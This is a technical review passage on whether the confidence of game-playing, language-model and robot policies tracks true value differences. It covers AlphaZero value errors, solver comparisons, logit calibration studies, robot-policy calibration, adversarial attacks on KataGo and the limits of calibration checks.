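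In ordinary tic-tac-toe, Grupen and colleagues could check every legal position. The program quickly learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent, but in some positions its value output confidently predicted a loss when the player to move could force a win, or the reverse. Errors were largest in positions the program rarely or never visited in training. In one example, the policy chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss.

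Optimal play hid these errors because it avoided most of the positions where they occurred. To find similar positions in the larger games, the researchers had a trained program play itself 100,000 times and forced it to make the move that its search rated least likely. They kept the endgame positions where the forecast's squared error was above 1, out of a maximum of 4. For a won or lost position, an error above 1 means the forecast had the wrong sign. They collected 10,241 positions in four-by-four tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four.

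Their remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. In self-play, the program sometimes draws its move from the value-based policy instead of the search. The program also compares each position with its rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped copies, and adds to the training data the copy whose forecast differs most from the original's.

| Game and method | Average squared error of the forecast | Average divergence between policy and values |
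|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero | 2.63 | 1.41 |
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe, VISA-VIS | 1.20 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four, AlphaZero | 2.36 | 0.975 |
| Connect Four, VISA-VIS | 1.29 | 0.425 |

The improvement is probably larger on these positions than it would be in general, because the researchers chose positions where AlphaZero made errors. Even so, an average squared error of 1.29 is high, since predicting zero for every position would give an error of at most 1.

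In ordinary tic-tac-toe, where the test covered every position, VISA-VIS made errors above 3 in 0.6% of positions, about one seventh of AlphaZero's share. A version of AlphaZero that started its training games from random positions made even fewer large errors but had higher divergence than ordinary AlphaZero. Grupen and colleagues take this as evidence that accurate values don't ensure agreement with the policy. The value-based policy's limited confidence may be part of the reason.

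### Strong play that loses the winning line

A program can win most of its games without finding the best move in every position. Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an expert if it finds an optimal move in every legal position. A champion only has to play well in the positions it can steer the game into.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested this distinction in Connect Four using Pons's solver. They trained AlphaZero from three random starting points and analysed 60 complete self-play games. The program's moves agreed with the solver 78.5% of the time, but every game contained at least one mistake. The first mistake usually came on the first or second move, so the first player often gave up the forced win immediately. In 56 positions reached by random moves, agreement was 58.9%.

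The solver takes into account how many moves remain as well as who wins, so a slower win or a faster loss also counts as a mistake. In one published game, the first player opened away from the centre and turned a forced win into a forced loss. The two sides made eight mistakes over 39 moves. Five changed the result under perfect play, and the other three changed only how long the game would last. The first player eventually won, which is also the result of Connect Four under perfect play, so the final result alone would not have revealed any of these mistakes.

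The agreement rate can also overstate the program's skill. At one point in the same game, five columns were equally good, so a random legal move would probably have matched the solver. The rate doesn't reflect confidence either, because a mistake counts the same whether the policy put 51% or 99% on the move.

Kong and colleagues may not have trained their networks enough to show what AlphaZero can achieve in Connect Four. They used 14,000 self-play games (20 rounds of 700), whereas Grupen and colleagues used 7.5 million for the same game.

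Mistakes in self-play can also affect what the value output learns. In the 60 games analysed, the solver scored 814 positions as lost for the player to move, but that player went on to win from 117 of them because the opponent failed to exploit the advantage. Training labels each position with the result of its game, so when this happens in training games, lost positions are labelled as wins. A value output that fitted these labels perfectly would reproduce some of the players' mistakes.

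Kong and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the policy for putting probability on the solver's best moves, to give it a better signal. In full Connect Four games, agreement with the solver rose to 84.9% and the first mistake came about four moves later on average, but the policy still played none of the 60 games perfectly.

The extra term worked much better in Chomp, in which players take turns removing rectangular pieces from a grid and whoever takes the top-left square loses. In all 60 games on a 10 × 11 board, the program agreed with the solver on every move that could be scored. But it found a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves on the same board.

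### Pokémon positions with a known difference

Competitive Pokémon is far from solved. Both players choose their moves at the same time, chance affects the damage, and part of the opponent's team is hidden. But a researcher can construct small positions and compute their results exactly. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes a program for the two-against-two format that combines a policy, a value output and a search for strategies that an opponent can't exploit.

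To test the value outputs, Yu built 17 positions by hand and generated 129 pairs. The two positions in a pair differ in a single fact, such as which Pokémon is faster or whether one has a burn, and that difference turns a certain win into a certain loss. A network that has learned the fact's importance should give the two positions very different values. Because nothing else differs, the network can't tell the win from the loss by some other feature that happens to go with it, as it could in ordinary samples.

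One older version's strength in play was a poor guide to what its value network had learned. Without search, the network passed only 26 of 170 such checks, but with a slow, exhaustive search, that version beat every other agent that Yu built over ten days of experiments.

The networks began by imitating human games, and in earlier versions, later rounds of self-play erased some of the correct tactical distinctions they had learned. The first version to keep these distinctions trained on positions from inside the search tree as well as those that occurred in games.

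Search also made the forecasts more accurate. In games against people on a public server, the final program's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.171 after search and 0.214 from the value network alone. The score after search improved from 0.22 in the first three turns to 0.10 from the eighth turn on. Some of this improvement occurs because the result still depends on luck early in the game. If a player's true chance of winning is 60%, even a perfect forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.24. But Yu also found that the value network was too optimistic early in the game, both in self-play and in the positions with computed results. More training and deeper search did not remove this bias.

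These results concern the value output. The policies were weak on their own, losing 71% of their games to a simple search that counted material one turn ahead. In games with simultaneous moves, a policy's confidence also shouldn't always follow the value gap. Suppose an attack is worth 1 against an unprepared opponent and 0 against a block, while a preparatory move is worth 0.25 and 0.5 in the same two cases. The best strategy is to attack 20% of the time and prepare 80%, even though both options are worth exactly 0.4 against an opponent who also plays perfectly.

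### What a confidence plot would require

The figures above don't show how policy confidence changes with the true value gap. Nim comes closest to supplying the data, because the nim-sum gives the value of every move. But in Nim, as in the attacker-defender game, the results of two moves always differ by 0 or 2, so a plot couldn't show confidence rising gradually with the gap. Repeating the test on pairs of winning moves would show how often a policy is nearly certain of one move when both lead to the same result, as it was in the six-heap starting position.

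Connect Four allows a more detailed plot because Pons's solver scores quick wins differently from slow ones, so the differences in score between moves vary in size. An experimenter could record the raw policy's logit for each legal move before any search, then plot the logit difference for every pair of moves against the difference in their solver scores. Repeating this with visit shares after 50, 800 and 10,000 search passes would show whether search raises or lowers confidence in wrong moves at each score difference.

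Forcing bad moves, as Grupen and colleagues did, would produce unfamiliar positions. The experimenter would have to keep the positions the network evaluated correctly as well as those it got wrong, because a sample chosen for large forecast errors can't show how often high confidence is justified.

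## Do language models and robot policies show the same relation?

Language models show part of the relation. When a model compares two images, the difference between its answer logits grows with the strength of the evidence, much as confidence grew with the potential difference in the attacker-defender game. But on wrong answers, the logit difference usually shrinks as the evidence gets stronger, the opposite of what Raghu and colleagues saw. Research on robot policies has so far mainly compared confidence with the success of the whole task, not with the value of alternative movements.

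Researchers use "confidence" for different numbers when they study these systems. A token probability is the probability a network gives to one piece of output, such as a letter or part of an encoded robot movement. Stated confidence is a percentage that a language model writes in its answer. Neither has to match the probability of success, which researchers can only estimate by running a task many times. A model can give the token "A" a probability of 99%, state a confidence of 70%, and be right half the time.

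Calculations without a named source are illustrations, not reported findings.

### Answer logits and the strength of the evidence

Kumaran and colleagues asked models questions with two possible answers and recorded the logits of the answer tokens. In three of the tasks, they generated the images themselves and controlled how strongly each one favoured either answer:

- Contrast: which of two patches of visual noise has the higher contrast?
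- Size: which of two circles, one above the other, is larger?
- Shape: is a square with rounded corners more angular or more round?

A fourth task asked which of two cities has the larger population, and a fifth used questions about blurred pictures.

Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B answered directly. The fourth model, Gemini Flash 3, writes out its reasoning first. Because its logits become extreme once it has written its answer, the researchers cut off its reasoning at 90% of its length and read the logits there.

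They ran four tests, from the weakest to the strictest:

1. The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it grows.
2. The logit difference moves steadily with the evidence, including its direction.
3. Among questions with equally strong evidence, answers with a larger logit difference are more often right.
4. The size of the logit difference rises with the evidence on right answers and falls on wrong ones, which is the folded-X pattern.

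Qwen passed all four on the three image tasks. In the contrast task, the slope was +8.08 on right answers and −1.11 on wrong ones. Raising the difference in contrast by 0.1 raised the average logit difference by about 0.81 when Qwen was right and lowered it by about 0.11 when it was wrong.

| Model and task | Slope on right answers | Slope on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
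| Qwen, size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Gemma 4, contrast | +58.51 | −12.80 |
| Gemini Flash 3, contrast | +13.84 | −19.10 |
| Qwen, city populations | +0.304 | −0.145 |
| Gemma 3, city populations | +0.678 | −0.589 |
| Qwen, counting in blurred images | +0.346 | +0.059 |
| Gemini Flash 3, counting in blurred images | +1.180 | −0.089 |
| Qwen, finding objects in blurred images | +1.218 | +0.019 |
| Gemini Flash 3, finding objects in blurred images | +0.623 | +0.136 |

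The scales differ between tasks and models, so slope sizes can only be compared within a row. Outside the blurred images, only Gemma 3 on contrast did not show the folded X, because its slope on wrong answers was flat. The researchers left out Gemma 4's results on size because the model was right only 50.9% of the time on that task.

The logit difference also predicted whether Qwen's answers were correct better than the strength of the evidence in the images did. In the contrast task, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the strength of the evidence and 0.926 for both together.

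For the city task, Kumaran and colleagues drew 50,000 pairs of cities with more than a million people each and measured the evidence by the ratio of the two populations. Qwen answered only 61.8% of the pairs correctly. The folded X still appeared, although the logit difference separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of just 0.59. A model can therefore show the pattern even if its confidence poorly predicts whether an individual answer is right.

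### A preference for one answer can imitate the pattern

Some of the models were biased toward one answer. When the two circles were the same size, Qwen's fitted probability of answering "BELOW" was only about 12.5%. In the city task, Qwen favoured option A, and was equally likely to choose either city when city A had about 58% of city B's population.

A model with a fixed preference like this can pass the third and fourth tests without any random error. Suppose its logit difference is 50 × (evidence that the lower circle is larger − 0.08), which gives it a shift about as large as Qwen's. If the evidence has a strength of 0.02, the model is wrong with a logit difference of size 3 when the lower circle is larger, and right with one of size 5 when the upper circle is larger. At a strength of 0.06, the sizes are 1 for the error and 7 for the correct answer. As the evidence gets stronger, confidence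 falls on errors and rises on correct answers solely because of the model's fixed bias against one of the words.

The contrast result is less exposed to this problem. In the contrast task, Qwen's preference shifted its choices by 0.019, while the evidence had to change by 0.088 for Qwen to go from choosing one answer 25% of the time to 75%. In the size task, the corresponding figures were 0.080 and 0.090. Gemma 3 had a similar preference in the size task, so the researchers repeated the third test relative to the model's point of indifference, and the result held.

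In the shape task, the boundary between "angular" and "round" was the point where each model switched from one answer to the other. On a scale from 0 (square) to 1 (circle), the boundary was 0.73 for Qwen and 0.38 for Gemma 3, so a shape at 0.5 counts as angular for Qwen and round for Gemma 3. Using a separate boundary for each model removes most of the effect of a fixed preference, but it also means that "correct" answers are those consistent with the model's usual answers rather than with an independent fact.

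### Withholding uncertain answers

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the logit difference predicts what a model does next. They showed Qwen its answers from the contrast task and told it to withhold any with less than a 60% chance of being correct. Qwen kept 12.3% of its answers, and 99.95% of those were right, compared with 92.2% of all its answers. The logit difference was a better predictor of which answers Qwen withheld (AUROC 0.840) than the strength of the evidence (AUROC 0.796).

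But 91.2% of the withheld answers were also right, far above the 60% in the instruction. Out of 1,000 answers, Qwen would withhold 877, about 800 of them correct. The researchers chose 60% because Qwen kept nearly every answer under more lenient prompts and withheld nearly every answer under stricter ones. Qwen could select a very reliable group of answers, but it didn't apply the percentage as a probability threshold.

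The paper describes Qwen's choices as close to those of a simple rule that withholds the answers with the smallest logit differences, because the two agreed on 91.6% of trials. But two rules that each kept a random 12.3% of answers would agree on 78% of trials by chance, because both would withhold most answers. If the simple rule kept as many answers as Qwen, about a third of the answers Qwen kept were not among those with the largest logit differences.

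### What the blurred images leave open

The blurred pictures came from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The questions were whether two groups of objects were equal in number or whether a particular object was present. Blur makes these questions harder without favouring either answer, so the first two tests don't apply. Using the logit difference together with the amount of blur still predicted correctness better than using blur alone, raising the AUROC by between 0.029 and 0.072.

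The folded X did not appear, since it requires a negative slope on errors. Kumaran and colleagues describe that slope as roughly flat in three of the four comparisons and positive for Qwen's counting. They say it was never negative, but their table gives −0.089 for Gemini's counting, one of the slopes they call flat. They conclude that they can't tell from these results whether the signal is normative, meaning whether it contains the information needed to calculate the probability of being right. The folded X is predicted for a known kind of evidence, and nobody knows how blur changes the evidence these models use.

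Qwen's strong bias towards "yes" is another difficulty. To reduce its influence, the researchers analysed only questions where "yes" was correct, so every wrong answer was a "no". The bias would then make right answers look more confident than wrong ones, whatever the picture showed. The Gemini results don't have this problem because they also include questions where "no" was correct.

Even a clear folded X doesn't show whether the logit difference represents the probability of being right or only the raw strength of the evidence. Kumaran and colleagues say that experimenters would have to vary the reliability of the evidence independently of its strength to tell these apart. If the same logit difference corresponded to 88% accuracy on clear images and 75% on noisy ones, the model would not be adjusting for reliability.

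### Evidence strength is not payoff

In all of these tasks, a right answer is worth the same however strong the evidence is. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the value gap is 1 on every question, whether the two contrasts differ by 0.01 or by 0.40. A policy whose confidence followed that gap exactly would be equally confident on every question. The study therefore measures how confidence responds to difficulty rather than whether it tracks value differences.

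### Choices between options of known value

The closest test for language models uses investments. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) had twelve models choose between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. One choice was between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The models answered with a single letter. For models with public weights, the researchers read the logits, and for the others they estimated preferences from repeated choices.

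The analysis treats the logit difference as a fixed multiple of the difference in utility, meaning how much the model in effect values each portfolio. This is the proportional relation from the first section, with utility in place of a known payoff. The models' choices were largely consistent with it in direction. The models rejected portfolios that had both lower returns and higher risk, ranked the others consistently and responded smoothly to small changes.

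The strength of preference was less stable. The logit difference between the same two portfolios could change when an option moved to another place in the list, or when the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one already there. All the models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. When one portfolio offers a higher return at a higher risk, the correct choice depends on an assumption about how much risk is acceptable, so the study can't give a true value gap for those pairs.

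Gambles have a known expected value, the average payoff over many repetitions. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) analyses how language models choose between a gamble and a certain amount. It models the probability of each choice as a softmax of the two options' values and compares five formulas for calculating those values. The simplest uses expected value alone, so it predicts an even split when the two options have the same expected value. For the main models in the first experiment, the fitted formulas matched 76% to 95% of the choices. Even a close match is only indirect evidence that token probabilities track value differences, because the formulas already assume that a preference strengthens as the difference in value grows, and the researchers fitted them to choices, not token probabilities.

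*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) gave language models a similar task. Each gamble had two equally likely outcomes, and the certain amount could be a gain or a loss. The best of the three formulas tested for predicting the choices combined the payoffs with a tendency to seek or avoid gambles regardless of their value. It explained about half of the variation (average R² of 0.51).

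In bandit tasks, the player learns the payoffs by trying the options. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) used five options, one paying out with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. It measured accumulated regret, which would grow by an average of 0.16 per round if the player chose at random. The gap between any two options is either 0.2 or 0, so this task couldn't show a gradual relation even with a record of the model's token probabilities. Early in the task, the model may also reasonably give the best option a low probability because it has little experience of it.

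Some studies use games with known solutions but score how well the models play. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) measured how often models chose an optimal move in tic-tac-toe and in Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, leaving out positions where every legal move was optimal. For Connect Four, it reports only win rates and game lengths. In *LLMs for Game Theory* (2026), LLaMA-7B played tic-tac-toe and reasoned further when its output was uncertain. The study measured the average result over 100 games and the number of queries. If such experiments recorded the logits of the legal moves, researchers could compare them directly with the true value gaps.

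### Stated beliefs in a game with hidden information

A language model can also write down its confidence separately from its choice. Joshi (2026) tested this in *Confident at the moment of action* with Regent Chess, a chess variant Joshi designed. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent. The Regent is the king at first, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer the status to another piece, and again after 15 more moves. The software logs every transfer, so the researcher can later check where the Regent was.

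On each turn, the model gave a move and a list of squares where the opponent's Regent might be, with a probability for each. The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played 80 games against a fixed program. Joshi looked at captures on squares the model had given a probability of at least 50%. None of the 22 such captures in the first batch of games took the Regent, and only 1 of the 40 in the second did.

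In the first batch, the model's Brier score for captures was 0.1445, about seven times worse than the 0.0203 from giving every remaining piece an equal chance. The high-confidence captures accounted for 99.3% of the difference.

Captures are an unfavourable sample, though. Joshi notes that players capture exposed pieces, which are less likely to be the Regent. The rules bias the sample further. Capturing the Regent ends the game, so each game can include many wrong captures but at most one right one.

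A second analysis avoids this by including every turn with a valid answer except those in the opening, when the Regent must still be the king. The model's Brier score was again worse than an equal guess, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. The share of turns with a valid answer fell from 85.6% in the model's first 25 turns to 47.8% in the next 25.

Joshi tested four other set-ups in fewer captures:

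| Model | High-confidence captures that took the Regent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, up to 4,096 output tokens | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, up to 16,384 output tokens | 4 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 |

The samples are so small that most of these rates don't clearly differ. Flash-Lite may also be unusual, because Joshi cites another benchmark on which it was the worst calibrated of 15 models.

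Joshi built an exact tracker with full access to the game's internal state. Once the rules no longer determined where the Regent was, even this tracker didn't reliably beat a guess that gave each possible piece equal probability. Joshi explains that the opponent's choice of a new Regent was fairly predictable, but the timing of its transfers was close to random. The model's low hit rate therefore doesn't show that it missed something a better player would have worked out. Its mistake was to state high probabilities when it should have spread the probability over many pieces.

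The model's moves also had little connection with its stated beliefs. In 91 captures, the captured piece stood on a square the model had named only 26.4% of the time. Random matching would have given 29.2%, which is not a statistically clear difference. (The paper says that the model named at least two squares in all 91 cases, but also that it named only one in 17 of the 24 matches.)

The model's stated probabilities describe where the Regent might be, not how good each move is, so a move that doesn't match them isn't necessarily bad. Taking an undefended queen can be worthwhile even if another piece is probably the Regent. In one game, the model gave 70% and 20% to two squares, captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be the Regent.

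### Robot policies and task success

Zollo and Zemel studied vision-language-action models, which output robot movements as tokens. One such model, OpenVLA, uses seven tokens for each movement, six for the arm and one for the gripper. The researchers averaged the highest probability for each of the seven tokens to get the model's confidence. If the highest probability is 80% for each arm token and 100% for the gripper token, the confidence is 83%. They measured this confidence before the robot moved and compared it with whether the robot completed the whole task.

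They tested four models in simulation, on sets of ten tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each set had 500 trials.

| Model and task set | Success rate | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 6.0 points |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 15.1 points |
| OpenVLA, 10 | 53.2% | 38.1 points |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 16.2 points |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 21.0 points |

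OpenVLA was worse calibrated on the sets where it failed more often, but a policy can succeed often and still be poorly calibrated. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of the Spatial trials, so its average confidence could exceed its success rate by at most 2.8 points, and most of its calibration error must be underconfidence.

The results also depend on how the researchers combine the token probabilities. Using the highest probability instead of the average reduced UniVLA's mean calibration error from 12.3 to 4.9 points but raised OpenVLA's from 17.0 to 25.1. Neither rule makes the combined probability a direct forecast of success, because the models learned to predict movements rather than results.

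Confidence measured before the robot moved sometimes predicted success little better than the average success rate did. On the Spatial set, OpenVLA succeeded in 82.8% of trials and its confidence had a Brier score of 0.150. Forecasting 82.8% for every trial would have scored 0.142, which is slightly better.

In OpenVLA's trials, calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. Zollo and Zemel point out that after a failure the robot can't undo, the probability of success should be close to zero, but the policy may still be nearly certain about its next movement.

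Prompt ensembling is one of two methods tested for improving the confidence estimates without changing what the robot does. It averages the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the original wording still controls the robot. This reduced OpenVLA's calibration error from 8.8 to 5.3 points on the Spatial set, from 6.0 to 3.6 on Object and from 15.1 to 11.6 on Goal. For another model, MolmoAct, the error barely changed, from 11.3 to 11.4 points.

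OpenVLA's Brier score improved much less, from 0.150 to 0.145 on the Spatial set, so averaging mostly corrected the general level of confidence. Rewording the instruction also often changed the movement. On the Spatial set, all six motion tokens matched those for the original instruction only 13.4% of the time. The averaged figure therefore doesn't measure confidence in the single movement the robot makes.

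The second method, action-wise Platt scaling, corrects each part of the movement separately because calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between the parts. The researchers used 20% of the trials to fit a multiplier and offset for each part, then averaged the corrected probabilities. On the remaining trials, this consistently gave a lower calibration error than a single correction for the whole movement, by almost 20% in some cases.

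Each of these comparisons uses the result of one sequence of movements, so they don't show how much worse another movement would have been. An experimenter could measure that value gap in the simulator by forcing the policy to take its second-choice movement from the same starting point.

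## What can a calibration check show about a policy's reliability?

If a policy passes a calibration check, its users know how often it is right at each level of confidence, on positions like those tested. They can then send low-confidence choices to a longer search, a second system or a person. The check gives much weaker grounds for trusting a confident choice, especially in unusual positions or against an opponent who is looking for the policy's mistakes.

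Calculations without a named source are illustrations, not reported findings.

### Sending doubtful choices to a second check

Suppose a perfectly calibrated policy makes 10,000 choices at four levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Choices | Errors | Average loss per error | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 400 | 0.1 points | 40 points |
| 80% | 2,000 | 400 | 0.3 points | 120 points |
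| 95% | 4,000 | 200 | 0.5 points | 100 points |
| 99% | 3,000 | 30 | 1 point | 30 points |
| All | 10,000 | 1,030 | 0.28 points | 290 points |

The user sends the least confident 10% of choices, all those made with 60% confidence, to a search. If the search corrects every error among them, it removes 39% of the errors but only 14% of the regret, or 40 of 290 points. Sending a random 10% would remove 29 points on average, so selecting by confidence helps, but not by much. Of the remaining 250 points, 130 come from errors the policy made with 95% or 99% confidence.

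The user could save more with the same amount of work by searching half of the choices at 80%. This would save about 60 points, because each error there loses three times as many points. To see this in advance, the user needs to estimate both the chance of an error and the points it would lose. Confidence gives only the chance, but a value output could estimate the loss, subject to its own errors.

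Calibration measures don't account for how many points each error loses. If each of the 30 errors at 99% confidence lost 10 points instead of 1, total regret would rise from 290 to 560 points and every calibration figure would stay the same. Regret must therefore be measured separately in a game such as the attacker-defender game, where some wrong choices are harmless and others are fatal.

The search can also be wrong. If it corrects 90% of the 400 errors but replaces 2% of the 600 correct choices with errors, and each error still loses 0.1 points, the gain falls from 40 points to about 35. A search that relies on the same network may fail on the same positions as the policy, as happened in the Nim position where millions of passes did not find the winning move.

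The user should choose the confidence threshold on one set of positions and measure the saving on another. In this example, 10% of choices go to search at a threshold of 70%, but more would if the policy met harder positions.

### Errors that cancel between groups

Calibration is an average, so overconfidence in one kind of position can cancel out underconfidence in another, as in the earlier example of a policy that was always 80% confident but right only 65% of the time on close choices. Overconfidence is especially hard to notice when it affects only a small group of positions. Suppose a policy is 99% confident everywhere but is right only 10% of the time on a kind of position that comes up once in 1,000. A random sample of 10,000 positions would contain about 10 of these, which would add about 9 errors. A calibrated policy would make about 100 errors, give or take 10 by chance, so the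 extra errors wouldn't stand out.

Experimenters can check calibration within each group, but they first have to think of the right groups. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 100 groups of 100 positions each, and a policy that is right 90% of the time, the standard error in each group is 3 percentage points. About five groups would appear miscalibrated by more than two standard errors by chance. A group that appears miscalibrated therefore needs a second test on new positions.

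KataGo, a strong open-source Go program trained in the style of AlphaZero, had a blind spot of this kind. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about defending Go programs, KataGo's developer David Wu describes positions in which a rule that almost never affects the result decides it. Neither the policy nor the value output accounted for this, and the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same when Wu changed the rule. His best guess is that the network had overgeneralised from the many similar positions where the rule makes no difference. The mistake would hardly show up in a test on ordinary games, because they rarely depend on the rule.

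### No serious errors in 10,000 positions

A test that finds no serious errors still leaves room for rare ones. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent positions is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large n, it is approximately

p = 3 / n.

With 10,000 positions, the limit is about 0.03% per position. At that rate, a policy that makes 40 moves in a game has a 1.2% chance of at least one serious error, if errors are independent. A single serious error in the test would raise the limit to about 0.05%.

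If the 10,000 positions make up 250 complete games, the experimenter can count games instead of positions. If none of the 250 games contains a failure, the limit is still about 1.2% per game, and the experimenter doesn't have to assume that errors within a game are independent. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 games without a failure, or 120,000 positions, and each position needs a trustworthy value.

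Detecting small differences between programs also takes large samples. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic, reports a margin of ±3 percentage points on a win rate measured over 1,000 games. The researchers fixed a large number of games in advance to establish a narrow advantage over a rival program.

These limits assume that the test positions are a random sample of those the policy will meet, and an opponent can make that assumption false. Suppose a policy makes a serious error in only one position in a million. A test of 10,000 random positions would miss the error 99% of the time, but an opponent who could steer every game to that position would always win.

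### An opponent trained to find weaknesses

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. During training, each program could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's internal numbers. It played by the normal rules against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from making the mistake this attacker exploited, and KataGo won all of the next 1,000 games. By the formula above, this puts the first attacker's true win rate below about 0.3%, but that bound doesn't apply to attackers trained later. When the researchers trained a second attacker against the protected version, it won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search.

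The second attacker also beat the unprotected KataGo when it searched:

| KataGo's search passes per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 network passes per move. At 10 million passes, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow for most uses. More search helped against the attacker, but KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million passes. The attacker was not a strong Go player in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

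For most of a game it was losing, KataGo typically forecast a better than 99% chance of winning. The forecast then collapsed, often one move before the loss that decided the result. On average, its forecasts approached their usual accuracy only about 40 to 50 moves before the end of the game. The attacker's own forecasts changed more slowly and were less confident.

KataGo won only 2.7% of the 1,000 games at 4,096 passes. If it had forecast a 99% chance of winning each one, its forecasts would have been about 96 percentage points too high. One such game among 1,000 ordinary ones would change the average error by only about 0.1 points, so a calibration check on ordinary games could still give a good result for the same network.

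A rule to call for help whenever the forecast fell below 90% would not have triggered for most of these games. These forecasts predict the game's result, and are not the policy's confidence in each move. A different program would have been a better second opinion, but still not a safe one. Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. However, one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the approach from the game records and used it to beat both Leela Zero and KataGo. Others have since beaten ELF OpenGo in the same way. Human reviewers may be more useful here, because even amateurs avoided the mistakes the attacker relied on.

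Equal strength in ordinary play doesn't imply equal resistance to such attacks either. In the card-game study, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, closely matched programs were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The researchers trained only one opponent for each program, so another training run could give a different gap.

### How later Go programs fared

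In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 search passes per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the newer networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 passes per move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000.

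Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. For nine rounds, one defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers trained new attackers against every version.

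| Program | Search passes per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from FAR.AI's summary of the work, *Beyond the Board*. The table doesn't rank the defences, because the attackers differed and some had more training than others.

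The December 2023 network also had an unrelated weakness. An attacker that exploited it won 91% of games when the network searched with 512 passes, although the researchers considered 64 enough for superhuman play. The attacker won less often when the network searched longer.

The defences worked much better against attackers that the program had already faced. After nine rounds, the final version lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 passes but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that each defence increased the resources needed for a successful attack but did not make one impossible.

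The network's design makes some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined convolutional and transformer layers in a network trained on human games. On 24 recorded games from the attack on KataGo, this reduced what the paper calls the attack probability from 70% to 24%. The squared error of the network's forecasts fell from 2.58 to 1.07. On a scale from −1 to 1, that is still slightly worse than the error of 1 from forecasting zero for every won or lost position. Recorded games also can't show how the network would perform against an attacker trained to beat it.

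In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer says the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many variations to cover with examples and nobody knows how to make a network handle all of them reliably.

Forecasts can also mislead when nobody has trained an attacker, because they depend on who is playing. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in each game. He lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning passed 99%, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) gives his estimated chance at the start of the third game as 99%, and he won that game. Before the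 match, Shin put his own chance of beating KataGo at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026).

The two figures may measure different things. A 99% estimate can be reasonable if both sides then play like a strong program, but much too high if one is a person who may make a serious mistake. Three games can't settle which figure was closer. If both are chances of winning a single game, the probability of exactly two wins in three is 2.9% at 99% and 2.7% at 10%.

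### From solved games to other tasks

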